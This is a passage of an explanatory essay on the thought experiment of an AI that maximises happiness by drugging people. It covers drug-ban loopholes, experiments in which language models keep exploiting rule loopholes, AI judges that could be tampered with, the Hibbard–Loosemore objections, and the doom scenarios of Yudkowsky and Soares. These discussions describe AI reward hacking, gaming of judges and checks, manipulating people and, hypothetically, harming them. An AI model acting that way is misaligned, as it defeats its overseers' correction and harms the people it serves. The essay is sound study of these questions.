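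In 2021 China banned many synthetic cannabinoids by their core chemical structure instead of by name. Detections fell from 112 that year to 14 in 2022, and only 3 of the 14 involved compounds outside the ban. Manufacturers still looked for a way round it. Xiang, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *Study of the Metabolic Profiles of “Indazole-3-Carboxamide” and “Isatin Acyl Hydrazone” (OXIZID)*, describe a new group of drugs built on a core that wasn't among the seven China had listed. The European Union Drugs Agency, in *Understanding Europe’s drug situation in 2026* (2026), says it has received more reports of a group of opioids called orphines, and thinks the likely reason is China's ban on another group, the nitazenes, in July 2025.

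Rock and colleagues can only compare dates, so they can't be sure that the Chinese bans caused the falls. If the bans did cause them, a well-chosen category worked much better than a list of names, at least until the end of 2022, which is more encouraging than Arbital's story. But some users of the new stimulants seem to have gone back to cocaine after the 2016 Act. Detections of cocaine rose from 597 in 2016 to 1,779 in 2022, although they had already been rising for several years. Cocaine was illegal throughout, which shows one limit of the analogy. People can break a law and hope to avoid punishment, but a penalty in a machine's utility function applies every time the machine considers the action.

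### Patching machines in practice

In the early 1980s Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, designed fleets for a naval wargame. It found that warships could also serve as the fleet's fuel tenders and trade places with damaged ships at the front. The organisers changed the rules so that trading places took longer, but the new rules created more loopholes than they closed. In one, a damaged ship sank itself so that it wouldn't make the fleet less agile. This comes from Lenat's account, quoted in a reader's comment on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong.

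*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment much closer to Arbital's story. The researchers built 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of them based on real regulations, and used reinforcement learning to train language models to score highly in them. Whenever a model exploited a loophole, the researchers added a written rule against it. They did this for 100 rounds in five of the simulations. The best scores mostly came early, but the models kept finding loopholes until the end. Later plans often kept the mechanism of earlier ones while appearing to comply better with the new rules. According to Liu and colleagues, this happened because many of the added rules described the visible form of an exploit but not its mechanism.

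Heavier penalties mostly delayed the discovery of loopholes. Even with penalties 20 times larger, the model found most of the loopholes that real regulators later closed. However, these were simulations in which another language model worked out the consequences of each plan, and the team didn't test whether human experts could have written better rules.

Patches have worked better in more limited settings. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a small testbed where researchers could detect when a model cheated. A flat penalty kept cheating below 20% and allowed the model's real performance to recover. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that the MiMo language model's developers used an AI agent to look for ways to cheat on their coding tasks. They closed the gaps it found and ran it again, until it could find no successful exploit in any of the task environments. Developers can inspect and change these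 environments more easily than the world in which people take heroin. Even there, a more capable agent might find an exploit that this one missed.

### Would anyone build such a machine?

Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI on human feedback, doubts that sensible people would do what the programmers in the story do. In a comment on Arbital, he agrees with the basic argument but sees it as a reason to reject the whole approach. A machine that maximises something while an ad hoc penalty rules out some bad solutions looks "totally doomed" to him. He expects reasonable people to explore designs that work, or that fail for subtler reasons. He argues that people who can't explicitly define what they want need a system that doesn't maximise an explicitly defined goal. He adds that AI researchers who dismiss the problem may simply mean that advanced systems won't pursue explicit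 goals of this kind.

Yudkowsky replied that he and Christiano might really disagree about whether advanced systems will search a rich set of options for the one that scores highest, which he thought they would. Christiano favoured "approval agents", which choose the actions an overseer would approve of most. Yudkowsky bet that these would also turn out to search this way once someone worked out the design in more detail. He accepted that the article should state more clearly that the problem depends on such a search.

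Christiano's reply is a good reason not to treat the story as a forecast. It doesn't show that developers will stop using patches, since the MiMo team was still closing exploits one by one in October 2026. But the team was removing ways to cheat on particular tasks and didn't have to make up for a bad definition of human happiness.

### Learning from the pattern of patches

In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, Armstrong suggests that a machine could treat its patches, the bans added after each mistake, as examples of a more general rule. He imagines a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its programmers forbid it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and they keep adding colours to the list. A better robot would infer from the list that it shouldn't break any vases.

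Armstrong hoped that this could also work when the cases were much less alike. A machine might infer "Don't imprison small children" from rules such as "Don't vacuum the cat" and "Don't use bleach on paintings." In the heroin story, a machine that learned this way might infer after a few bans that its programmers objected to producing pleasure with no regard for the rest of a person's life. It would then leave people's brains alone without a separate rule. Armstrong left open whether any set of examples would be rich enough, and whether the machine might learn to manipulate people instead.

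One reader of the essay was fairly hopeful, because neural networks tend to learn simple rules that fit their examples, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another replied that this helps only when the intended rule is the simpler one. If people reward a machine by pressing a button, the simplest explanation of the reward may be that someone pressed the button, for whatever reason. The same difficulty applies to heroin, because "no drugs" is simple and fits the early bans, but it would forbid antidepressants and allow the changes to people's brains. Armstrong later commented that he no longer really agreed with the essay.

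Experiments with language models suggest that examples work better when the model also learns the reasons behind them. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes training models first on documents that discuss a specification of how they should behave, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models given identical examples could adopt different values, depending on the specification in the documents. In May 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that some of its training had reduced the misbehaviour it was testing for without reducing misalignment on separate measures. It reported better results from teaching its model Claude to explain why some actions were better than others. These results support a version of Armstrong's idea that gives the machine explanations along with its patches. But his method can help only if what the machine learns changes its goal, and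 in the story the goal changes only when the programmers edit it.

Anthropic also warned that the less successful training was risky because it made the remaining misalignment harder to detect. Arbital points out that early tests provide weaker evidence once a system can predict what its designers would correct. Its good behaviour may then reflect that prediction and not its goals. Such a system would also understand much of what its designers had originally wanted.

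## The objection that so capable a machine would know what was meant

A machine that can predict how its programmers would react to heroin must know a good deal about what they meant by happiness. Many people object to the story because they find it hard to believe that a machine could understand chemistry, politics and psychology well enough to drug people against their will, and still get a simple request so badly wrong. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists this objection first among common reactions. Hibbard and the AI researcher Richard Loosemore have both defended it in print, with rather different arguments.

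### Hibbard and the smiley faces

In 2006 Hibbard objected that Yudkowsky's scenario of a galaxy full of molecular smiley faces was contradictory, because it assumed a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one. He wrote that even simple neural networks could learn that distinction, and that face recognition systems were already identifying particular people in surveillance video. He expected that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a system that recognised human expressions more accurately than any person.

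Yudkowsky replied to Hibbard that "the AI *is* the code", so it isn't handed the code to review and return if the code does the wrong thing. People judge how stupid an outcome is by how far it is from what they wanted, and a machine with a different goal has no reason to share that judgement. A young machine can't yet make molecular smiley faces, so its programmers never get the chance to correct it for making one. Once it can make them, their enormous number would outweigh any frowns from the programmers.

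In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky illustrates how hard it is to teach a concept by example with a story that he says may not be true. US Army researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest. It then sorted 100 new photographs correctly, but in the Pentagon's tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

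Any set of labelled examples fits more than one rule. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels can take 2^65,536 forms, and the number of ways to divide those forms into smiles and non-smiles is 2 raised to that number. A learner has to favour some of these rules over others, and it may favour different ones from its teacher.

In a further message, Hibbard complained that Yudkowsky hadn't shown a general problem and was relying on primitive systems that "fail trivially". This criticism of the tank story is fair, since careful researchers would have photographed some empty forest on a cloudy day.

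But the contradiction Hibbard saw doesn't arise in the machine he proposed in 2001. Its score would come from the early, hard-wired recogniser of happiness, even after the machine had developed a much better understanding of faces. The machine could distinguish a smiley face from a person while its recogniser still gave the smiley face the highest score.

In 2004 Hibbard proposed that machines should keep relearning what happiness looks like, guided by people's agreement, so that their recogniser of happiness would no longer be fixed. Yudkowsky thought a powerful machine would then mass-produce whatever its recogniser classified as people agreeing.

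### Loosemore's argument

Loosemore, who was at Wells College in New York State, wrote about a scenario closer to heroin. In 2012 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had suggested in the *New Yorker* that a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's response to reward. Loosemore called this machine the Maverick Nanny and argued that it could not exist. He expanded the case in a longer essay of 2015. His argument runs roughly as follows:

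1. A machine able to force the drip on everyone, despite their resistance, would have to be extremely intelligent.
2. A machine that intelligent would know that its reasoning can go wrong. Its concepts are vague at the edges, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut its searches short.
3. When it concludes that people's happiness requires the drip, it has overwhelming evidence that the conclusion is mistaken. People protest, and its programmers tell it that the plan comes from a design error.
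4. It can carry on only by treating its own conclusions as beyond question, which Loosemore calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility".
5. A machine that knows it is fallible but acts as if it were infallible has a contradiction at the centre of its design.
6. This flaw would not appear on just one occasion. The machine would have ignored inconvenient evidence throughout its development.
7. A machine that had done so could never have become extremely intelligent.

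On this argument, the last step contradicts the first, so the Maverick Nanny is impossible. The sixth step rests mainly on the suggestion in Loosemore's 2015 essay, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, that such a machine would have spent "its entire childhood" behaving this way. He insists that the argument assumes only that the machine meets ordinary standards of consistency, not that it shares human morals. He also predicts that a machine built with this contradiction would notice it and redesign itself to be more stable.

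### Many weak constraints

Loosemore thinks people find the Maverick Nanny believable because they are imagining a particular design, which he calls "Canonical Logical AI". Such a machine stores its knowledge as statements made of symbols with clear meanings. Its goal is another such statement, and it chooses actions by calculating expected utility. A single faulty statement about happiness can therefore misdirect everything it does.

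Loosemore prefers a design he calls "swarm relaxation". Large numbers of small elements, many with no clear meaning on their own, keep adjusting to one another until they satisfy as many as possible of the weak constraints between them. People seem to do something similar when they work out a smudged word from its legible letters, the sentence and the subject together. In Loosemore's design, the machine's goals work in the same way as its thinking, so no single definition of happiness controls what it does.

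Suppose a machine defines happiness by 100 equally weighted constraints. Some concern pleasure and smiling, and others concern what people say about their lives, whether they agreed to what is happening to them, and whether they still see their friends. Heroin might satisfy 10 of the 100, and treating depression 85. If the programmers got one constraint wrong, each score would change by a point at most, and heroin would still score far lower. If the machine measured only pleasure, one such mistake would decide the outcome.

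Loosemore wrote that there were no human-level intelligences built on logic, but about seven billion built from weak constraints, namely people. This is a good reason to distrust confident predictions about what logical machines will inevitably do. It is less convincing as evidence that minds built from weak constraints avoid heroin, since some people take it knowing what it does.

A machine that searched hard for ways to satisfy its constraints could also exploit them. Several of the 100 constraints depend on what people say or want, and the machine could satisfy those by altering the people. In 2012, Hibbard admitted that his own proposal had much the same fault.

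### Knowing what was meant and acting on it

The standard answer to the objection is that the machine would know what its programmers meant and would give them heroin anyway. The best-known version is Rob Bensinger's 2013 essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care". He imagines someone whose wish to a superintelligence has gone horribly wrong. The wisher concludes that the disaster must be impossible, because a superintelligence is smart enough to understand the wish and powerful enough to grant it, and nobody built this one to be cruel. The wisher has overlooked the possibility that the machine understands the wish perfectly but has a different goal. Bostrom gives the same answer in *Superintelligence*.

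What the programmers meant is a fact about people, so it belongs in the machine's world model along with facts about chemistry and traffic. But the machine chooses actions using its utility function. If that function doesn't refer to what the programmers meant, the fact only helps the machine predict what they will do.

Bensinger adds that programmers have to write the machine's goal at the beginning, before they or the machine fully understand human values. They could tell it to adopt the right goal once it is clever enough to work out what that is, but they would have to write this instruction correctly too. If they managed to make a machine care about their real intentions, Bensinger says, they would have solved the original problem.

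The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the same distinction in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He expects it to help if AI systems understand ideas such as "helpfulness", but thinks the main difficulty is getting them to pursue what people want for its own sake. He borrows an example from the philosopher Toby Ord, in which people train AI agents to get bananas in a complex environment that requires understanding humans. The agents might come to understand good behaviour better than their trainers do, and behave well whenever it earns them bananas, but their goal would still be to get bananas.

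Carlsmith's other example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, so we could say loosely that evolution "meant" sex for reproduction. Someone who has studied biology knows this and may still use contraception. They want sex and affection, which used to lead to children more reliably, and learning where those desires came from doesn't replace them with a desire for as many children as possible. Knowing how reproduction works also allows people to prevent it.

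The comparison with machines isn't exact. As Carlsmith notes, people had no concept of a gene until very recently, so evolution could hardly have given them the explicit goal of passing genes on. Trainers might find it easier to give a machine the right goal if it already understood that goal. Carlsmith also allows that the systems that do best in training could be the ones that actually have the goal their trainers are selecting for.

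### Does the answer defeat Loosemore?

Loosemore's argument is weaker if the machine has a separate, fixed utility function. Such a machine may have concluded only that the dopamine drip will raise its measure, U, more than anything else would. This may be true, and then the conclusion isn't the mistake that his third step takes it to be. The protests show that the programmers chose the wrong U. The machine can agree and still carry on, because a utility function isn't a belief and evidence can't make it false. It doesn't need a doctrine of infallibility, since it could check its reasoning about the drip repeatedly and reach the same conclusion.

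His sixth step then fails too. If the machine ignores evidence about physics or politics, its plans go wrong and it scores lower on U, so it has a reason to take that evidence seriously. Disregarding what its programmers meant doesn't lower its score unless they can still stop it. A machine could therefore learn to reason well about everything, including its programmers, without ever adopting their goals. Even if it redesigned the way it reasons, as Loosemore advises, it would have no reason to replace U, because it would expect a new goal to lead to a lower score on U.

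Loosemore's objection is stronger when the machine receives its goal as a sentence. If the programmers type "make people happy" and the machine has to work out what they mean, its interpretation is a belief that can be wrong. People's protests, and everything anyone has written about happiness, are then evidence about the goal itself. A machine that still took the sentence as a request for heroin would be bad at understanding language, and would probably misunderstand much else. His opponents Muehlhauser and Helm invited this criticism by comparing the machine to a "Golem Genie" that takes its instructions literally, which does sound like a failure to understand.

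In the earlier example, heroin scored 50 on the measure and did 40 points of harm. Whether learning about addiction would turn the machine away from heroin depends on how the score is defined. If it is a fixed measure of pleasure, heroin still scores 50 after the machine has read about addiction. If it is the machine's own best judgement of how well a person's life is going, the machine might put heroin at 50 after reading about the pleasure, but the score would fall towards −40 as it read on about addiction. The machine would then go back to treating depression, which scores 20.

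This works only if the goal uses the right concept. A machine might instead pursue felt pleasure, and understand it thoroughly. Carlsmith describes an AI that learns to get out of mazes in which a green arrow always marks the exit. In a maze where the arrow is somewhere else, the AI may go to the arrow, even if it understands what an exit is. Similarly, training a machine to make people happy might leave it with the goal of giving them pleasure, and a better understanding of pleasure would then only lead it to choose heroin sooner.

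By 2015 Hibbard accepted that designers have to connect an AI's goal to its understanding. In his book that year, he warns that an AI told only to maximise profits would kill or steal if it could avoid the legal consequences. It would know the social norms against such acts, but would respect them only if its instructions included them.

Hibbard proposed to make the connection in two stages. The first program observes people and builds a model of the world, without acting in it. The second shows possible futures to the simulated people in that model, asks each of them to rate those futures from 0 to 1, and acts to raise the average rating. In this design a better understanding of people does improve the goal, because it makes the ratings more accurate.

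### The 2015 discussion on LessWrong

Loosemore posted his longer essay on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky had founded, and much of the early argument there concerned the word "benevolence". One reader suggested calling the machine's coded version of benevolence B001. The reader accepted that a machine built to maximise B001 might realise that people would have preferred a different version, B002, but asked why it would change itself to maximise that instead. Loosemore replied that this merely repeated the account his essay set out to refute. He had used "benevolence" in its ordinary sense, and was writing about the difference between that sense and the coded version.

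Another reader accused Loosemore of equivocating. If "benevolence" means whatever the code defines, the machine may be right that coercing people is benevolent. If it means real benevolence, nothing in the scenario suggests that the machine has any opinion about it. The reader did agree with him that MIRI shouldn't have described a machine that merely maximises happiness as benevolent. Loosemore called the comment rude and incoherent and said it wasn't worth his time. But he needed to answer the question about B001, because it was a compact form of the standard answer.

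Loosemore's argument about what the programmers could do was stronger. The scenarios are supposed to show that a machine goes wrong even when its designers try hard to make it kind. He argued that rejecting his solution because designers might not use it would therefore be a bait-and-switch. A critic answered that the scenarios were only illustrations, and that designers could probably guard against any particular failure but couldn't expect to think of every failure in advance.

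As part of his solution, Loosemore proposed "checking code" that would compare the machine's plans with what the programmers said they intended. Yudkowsky had called this kind of check "an extremely good idea", but warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why the machine would do that before checking whether it was allowed to.

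The two men seem to have had different programs in mind. If the machine maximises approval, brain surgery is an effective way to get it. Loosemore is right if the machine must instead get approval before it carries out any plan, because it would then need approval for the surgery too. The rule would still have to cover less obvious cases, such as a machine that describes its plans in whatever way is most likely to get them approved.

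Loosemore also expected people to object that he had simply redefined "superintelligence" to mean something too clever to make this mistake. He answered that this objection fails if there are substantive grounds for distinguishing two kinds of machine. He would have such grounds if a badly chosen goal damaged the rest of a machine's reasoning, as he claims in his sixth step. But a bad goal need not cause that damage in a machine with a separate utility function.

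### Where a system keeps its goals

The dispute therefore depends on whether a real system stores its goals apart from its understanding. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that no system could do so and still cope with the real world. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns can go in roughly 4 × 10^88 ways, more than the number of particles in the universe. Real life offers far more possibilities, so a machine that first built a neutral picture of the world and then scored every course of action would never finish. Animals avoid the problem because their values direct their attention from the start. An animal that tastes a bitter berry spits it out without considering the alternatives.

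This is a good argument against a perfect maximiser, but the machine in the fable doesn't have to be perfect. Chess programs have a fixed definition of winning, separate from their stored knowledge of chess, and they have long beaten the best human players by concentrating on promising moves. The machine in the fable only has to read one article and compare heroin with what it was already doing. Heylighen himself accepts that a developer could force a strict utility function on a language model, though he thinks this would make the model less intelligent and invite the disasters people fear.

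Researchers could test a system by improving its understanding without changing its goals. They might teach it what ten years of addiction does to a person and see whether it still recommends the drug. It should stop if its goal is people's wellbeing as it understands wellbeing, but if its goal is a separate measure of pleasure, it should describe the harm accurately and keep recommending the drug.

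A change of plan wouldn't be conclusive, because a system that behaved well only to earn bananas might change its plans too. Carlsmith mentions that researchers might read a system's objectives from its internal states, which would help if they learned to do it reliably. Language models are an obvious place to try this, since they learn early in training what people mean by words such as "harmlessness" and "honesty". However, *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* cautions that a system can understand such words without being motivated by them.

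## The view that models trained on human writing need no crude definition

The machine in the fable was given its measure of happiness before it opened the encyclopedia, whereas a language model is trained on most of its text before anyone gives it a goal. As *Language models and psychological sciences* (2023) explains, developers show the model passages from a huge collection of text and hide the next word. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and training adjusts billions of internal numbers to make these predictions more accurate.

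To predict the next words well, the model has to learn a lot about the people who wrote the text. If a heroin addict's memoir breaks off after "I would have given anything to stop, but by then", a model that had learned only that heroin feels wonderful would continue it badly. It would do better if it had also learned what withdrawal is like, how addicts talk about their families and what they regret. Other passages require it to predict what a nurse asks before giving morphine, or how people react when someone drugs a stranger's drink. An encyclopedia article about heroin describes overdoses and dependence as well as euphoria, so the same text that could suggest using heroin to make people happy also contains reasons not to.

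The programmers in the fable used a crude measure because they had no other way to tell a machine what happiness was. Programmers today can use the word itself, because the system has already seen how people use it. The objection raised by Hibbard and Loosemore now has a basis in real systems, which it lacked when each of them first made it. How far this removes the danger depends on how well models understand people and whether that understanding shapes what they try to do.

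### How well models predict people

The largest test of the first point comes from psychology. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, collected 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. They described every experiment in ordinary language, including gambling games and memory tests. They then further trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on the choices of 90% of the participants in each experiment, and tested it on the other 10%. They called the resulting model Centaur.

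Each model assigned a probability to each choice a person might make next. It was scored by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice, so lower scores are better. Centaur averaged 0.44, while the specialised models that psychologists had designed for particular kinds of experiment averaged 0.56. Centaur beat them in all but one experiment. Roughly, Centaur gave the actual choice a probability of 64%, and the specialised models gave it 57%.

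Llama's score without the extra training is more relevant to the argument about heroin. It was 0.58, or about 56%. Training on general text had made Llama almost as good at predicting people in these experiments as models built for the purpose.

Centaur also predicted people's behaviour well in unfamiliar experiments. Its training included a game about spaceships looking for treasure, and its predictions remained good when the game featured magic carpets instead. In a gambling task with three options, a kind absent from its training, it scored 0.42, against 0.62 for plain Llama and 0.98 for a specialised model (lower is better). In another test, it predicted players' behaviour in economic games correctly 64% of the time for humans, but only 35% of the time for an artificial player with matching statistics. People who had taken the same test showed a similar pattern.

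Whalen points out in *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior* that most of the participants were educated people from industrialised Western countries. A more basic limit is that the experiments recorded what people chose, and people often choose things they later regret. A model could predict very accurately that a gambler will play another round, or that an addict will take another dose, without showing whether the choice was good for them. Llama was also trained on plenty of writing about regret, but Centaur's scores don't measure what it learned from that.

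Knowing people well also makes it easier to influence them. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, published by Hackenburg and colleagues in June 2026, reported that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The machine in Arbital's story planned an advertising campaign to get people to consent to heroin. A system that understood people well would be better at both designing such a campaign and seeing why its programmers would hate it.

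### Barnett's argument

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that MIRI's researchers should have become more optimistic after the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model at the time. He acknowledged that they had never expected advanced AI to lack an understanding of human values. His argument was about value identification, his term for having a function that people can use to tell good outcomes from bad ones.

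Developers could describe an outcome to a model such as GPT-4, ask how good it was, and use the answer as the measure that another system tries to increase. A machine that understood human values perfectly would be no use for this if it lied or stayed silent, but GPT-4 would answer. Barnett thought its moral judgements were approaching those of an average person, and he expected later models to improve on them. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about good outcomes, and he considered getting a system to pursue them a separate, unsolved problem.

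In the fable, the programmers could describe each plan to the model before the machine acted on it. If the model judged plans as an ordinary person would, it would give a terrible score to heroin and to every substitute the machine came up with, so the programmers would not need an endless list of bans.

Barnett took most of his evidence that MIRI had expected this part to be hard from MIRI's own examples. In an essay by Yudkowsky, someone wants a genie to rescue their mother from a burning building but wishes only for her to be further from its centre, so the genie throws her out. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher who later became its president, used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called it "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI. Barnett replied that language models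 generally do what people intend, and that he didn't expect near-future systems to fail badly at tasks like filling a cauldron.

He also guessed that MIRI's researchers had seen things differently because they expected machines to master language only shortly before becoming far more intelligent than people, too late for that mastery to help. Bensinger has acknowledged that neither he nor Yudkowsky predicted that AI would handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised someone else's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English".

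A year later Barnett admitted that he had worded the post carelessly, and restated its main point. He wrote that around 2015, many people who worried about AI imagined that a general AI given a slightly wrong goal would pursue it rigidly to an extreme. Language models don't usually behave like that. This version is easier to check than the original because it concerns what systems do rather than what MIRI's researchers once believed.

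### What Yudkowsky, Bensinger and Soares replied

Yudkowsky answered that he had never thought, since 1996, that a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what a human would approve of. The hard part, as in Bensinger's essay about the genie, was getting the machine to care. The complexity of human wishes made that harder, because complex goals are more difficult to install reliably than simple ones. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might well be needed but would be no reason to think the machine would work.

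Barnett objected that this rebutted a claim he had explicitly said he wasn't making. Bensinger then addressed Barnett's actual claim, and said he didn't think MIRI had ever considered a usable function of this kind an important part of the problem. He pointed out that a short piece of code could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered what was good, and nobody would think this solved much. Other readers thought the comparison unfair, because a stranger on the phone is slow, knows nothing about the situation and may be much less clever than the AI asking the question. A language model could have all the information the AI has and check its plans as quickly as it makes them.

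That seems right, and it means the model can give much better advice than a stranger could. But being able to give good advice doesn't give the AI a reason to follow it, which was Yudkowsky's point.

MIRI's writings support both sides' accounts of the history. In an early version of the abstract for *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares warned that a superintelligent machine will act as programmed, "but the fit between human intentions and formal specification could be poor", which sounds like the problem Barnett described. But the abstract Soares quoted in reply to Barnett warns that even a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended", which supports Yudkowsky's account. MIRI evidently worried about both problems, and progress on either should matter. Barnett himself thought MIRI's current arguments were far more important than its past ones.

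In the most useful reply to the argument itself, Soares accepted that GPT-4 could say what to do if a woman was in labour and the car had a flat tyre. He argued that the hard part is finding a goal that would still be good if a very powerful system pursued it as far as it could. Ordinary people can't state such a goal directly, so a model that judges as well as they do can't be expected to either. He thought it better to have the machine work out what careful humans would want, but warned against using a language model's picture of those humans as the standard, because small mistakes in the picture could grow into large differences.

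As with the railway junction, a judge model could rate almost every plan sensibly and still lead a machine to cause a disaster by giving one harmful plan the top score. That plan is more likely to be one that hardly anyone has written about. It is very unlikely to be an ordinary description of heroin, because the judge was trained on so much writing about heroin.

Barnett accepted a version of this. He wrote in the discussion that a human-level specification of values might produce strange errors when a system optimised it to the extreme, and that people would still need ways to supervise systems more capable than themselves. He hoped millions of AIs with roughly human ability and good values could help with that supervision.

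Another participant asked what goal a system would learn from training on a judge model's scores. It might learn to pursue outcomes that are good for people. It might instead pursue outcomes that the judge rates highly, in which case tampering with the judge would serve its goal as well as helping people would. Or it might pursue outcomes that the judge would rate highly if it were working normally, which rules out tampering but not the judge's ordinary mistakes. As long as the judge is accurate and the system can't tamper with it, all three goals lead to the same behaviour, so the training scores can't show which one the system has learned.

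Better knowledge of people wouldn't necessarily lead a model to adopt the right goal. As another reader observed, a better world model makes human wellbeing easier for training to pick out as a goal, but also felt pleasure, high ratings and every other concept the model has learned. The result depends on which of these training makes the system most likely to adopt. The optimists in the discussion thought that instruction-following models were already good evidence on that question. One of them asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and didn't share them, and nobody could point to a measurement of its motives that settled the matter.

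### An AI trained to delight its users

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) make a case that hardly relies on programmers writing a bad definition of happiness. If it had, language models would have been a problem for it. Their example is Mink, an imaginary chatbot whose makers train it to keep users engaged and delighted, and they ask what it would want if it became far more capable.

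Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2025) summarises a series of scenarios. In the simplest, which Yudkowsky and Soares treat as a toy example, Mink keeps people in cages and makes them chat all day and say how much they enjoy it, much like the old story of the smiles. In the next, Mink prefers artificial partners that are always delighted, so it has no use for people and kills them.

After that, the connection with happiness becomes weaker. Yudkowsky and Soares compare Mink to humans, who evolved taste buds that led them to food that provides energy, then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides none. In 2023, researchers Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found that certain odd strings of text, one of them apparently an internet username, had unusual representations inside a language model and drew bizarre replies from it. Strings like these might be Mink's equivalent of sucralose,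 and it might come to enjoy them more than any real conversation. In another scenario, Mink develops a taste for angry conversations, for reasons that nobody could have predicted.

Alexander compares the odd strings to opioids, which can activate a person's sense of reward more strongly than anything rewarding does. In this comparison, the machine takes the role of the drugged person in the original fable. He adds that someone who had never heard of opioids would sincerely say she wanted ordinary human things instead of heroin. In the same way, Mink might honestly report that it wanted good conversations with people, and find out otherwise only when it came across something it liked more.

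This version of the argument doesn't need a crude definition or a machine that misunderstands people. It would still hold if Mink knew everything ever written about addiction. But the argument gives much less support to the prediction that an AI would hand out heroin. Yudkowsky and Soares write that "None of these vignettes are predictions", and that a mature AI's preferences are practically impossible to foresee. They are still very confident that those preferences would be bad for people, because most of the things a mind could want don't involve happy, healthy humans.

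How convincing this is depends on how closely training ties a system's preferences to what its trainers reward. If the tie is as loose as the one between evolution and a taste for sucralose, the book's pessimism is reasonable. But developers choose what a model reads and how they correct it, and can test and retrain it, while evolution had no intended result. Barnett has since written a critique of the book with two colleagues, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). As its title suggests, scenarios that aren't offered as predictions are hard to falsify. The three wrote it for the website of Mechanize, an AI company that critics had accused of doing work that would destroy the world, so they had a stake in the answer.

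*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* takes a position between them. Image classifiers sometimes fail on altered pictures that no human would get wrong, which suggests that their concepts differ from ours, but they can still be reliable enough for practical use. An AI with a slightly alien idea of helpfulness might also be reliable enough. The essay is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares, but still argues that depending on strange motives in a system smarter than people is extremely dangerous.

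### What models say they would do

Researchers can also put the machine's choice to a language model. Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), in *SciFi-Benchmark*, did this with decisions that robots and AIs face in 824 works, mostly science fiction films, series and novels, along with 95 scientific books. They had a language model recall the important moments in each work, turn them into questions and write good and bad alternative answers, which produced 9,056 questions. For the evaluation they used 51 questions with 264 answers that people had labelled as acceptable or not.

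In one question, taken from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the model is an advanced AI built to optimise paperclip production, and it could convert all atoms, including those in humans, into paperclips. Google's Gemini model, given a list of rules for good behaviour, rejected the answers that put paperclips above everything else. It accepted stopping to ask its creators for clarification and looking for methods that harmed nobody. The people who labelled the answers had made the same choices.

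Over the whole evaluation, the model's answers matched people's judgments 79.4% of the time without any rules and 95.8% with them. People found the fictional machines' decisions acceptable in only 21.2% of cases. The gap between models and fiction is less impressive than it looks, because plots depend on things going wrong. Still, when a model was given a goal much like the one in the old thought experiments and told it could pursue the goal whatever the consequences, it correctly rejected that approach.

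The model was less dependable when researchers added instructions meant to mislead it. Sermanet and colleagues give its agreement without the rules as 23.3% in their abstract and 51.3% in their introduction. With the rules, it is about 92% in both. So the model retained its knowledge of what people want, but whether its answers reflected that knowledge depended heavily on what else was in the prompt.

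Human writing also contains ideas that developers wouldn't want a model to adopt. The researchers generated their rules from the same science fiction. One rule, drawn from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, about a robot uprising, forbade violence against humans "unless in immediate self-defense". The researchers had to add a process for finding and amending such rules.

Answers of this kind are weak evidence of how a model would act. The model marks the acceptable options on a list that includes obviously harmful ones. It gains nothing by choosing badly, and its training data may have included many discussions of paperclip machines that make the expected answer clear. A person applying for a job in a pharmacy would say that stealing morphine is wrong, whether or not they would steal it. The machine in the fable had to find its own plan, and that plan would enormously increase the measure it was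 built to raise. A closer test would give a model a long task, a score for users' happiness and some harmful ways to raise that score that nobody had pointed out.

### Aims in prose and scores in training

AI companies now describe what they want from their systems in ordinary language. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways and keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. It says Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is engaging, someone we go back to because they improve our lives and not because we feel compelled to. It accepts that people will rely on Claude for some things, provided they would endorse that reliance on reflection. Almost no one would endorse relying on heroin in this way, even though it would score well on a measure of how good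 people felt an hour later.

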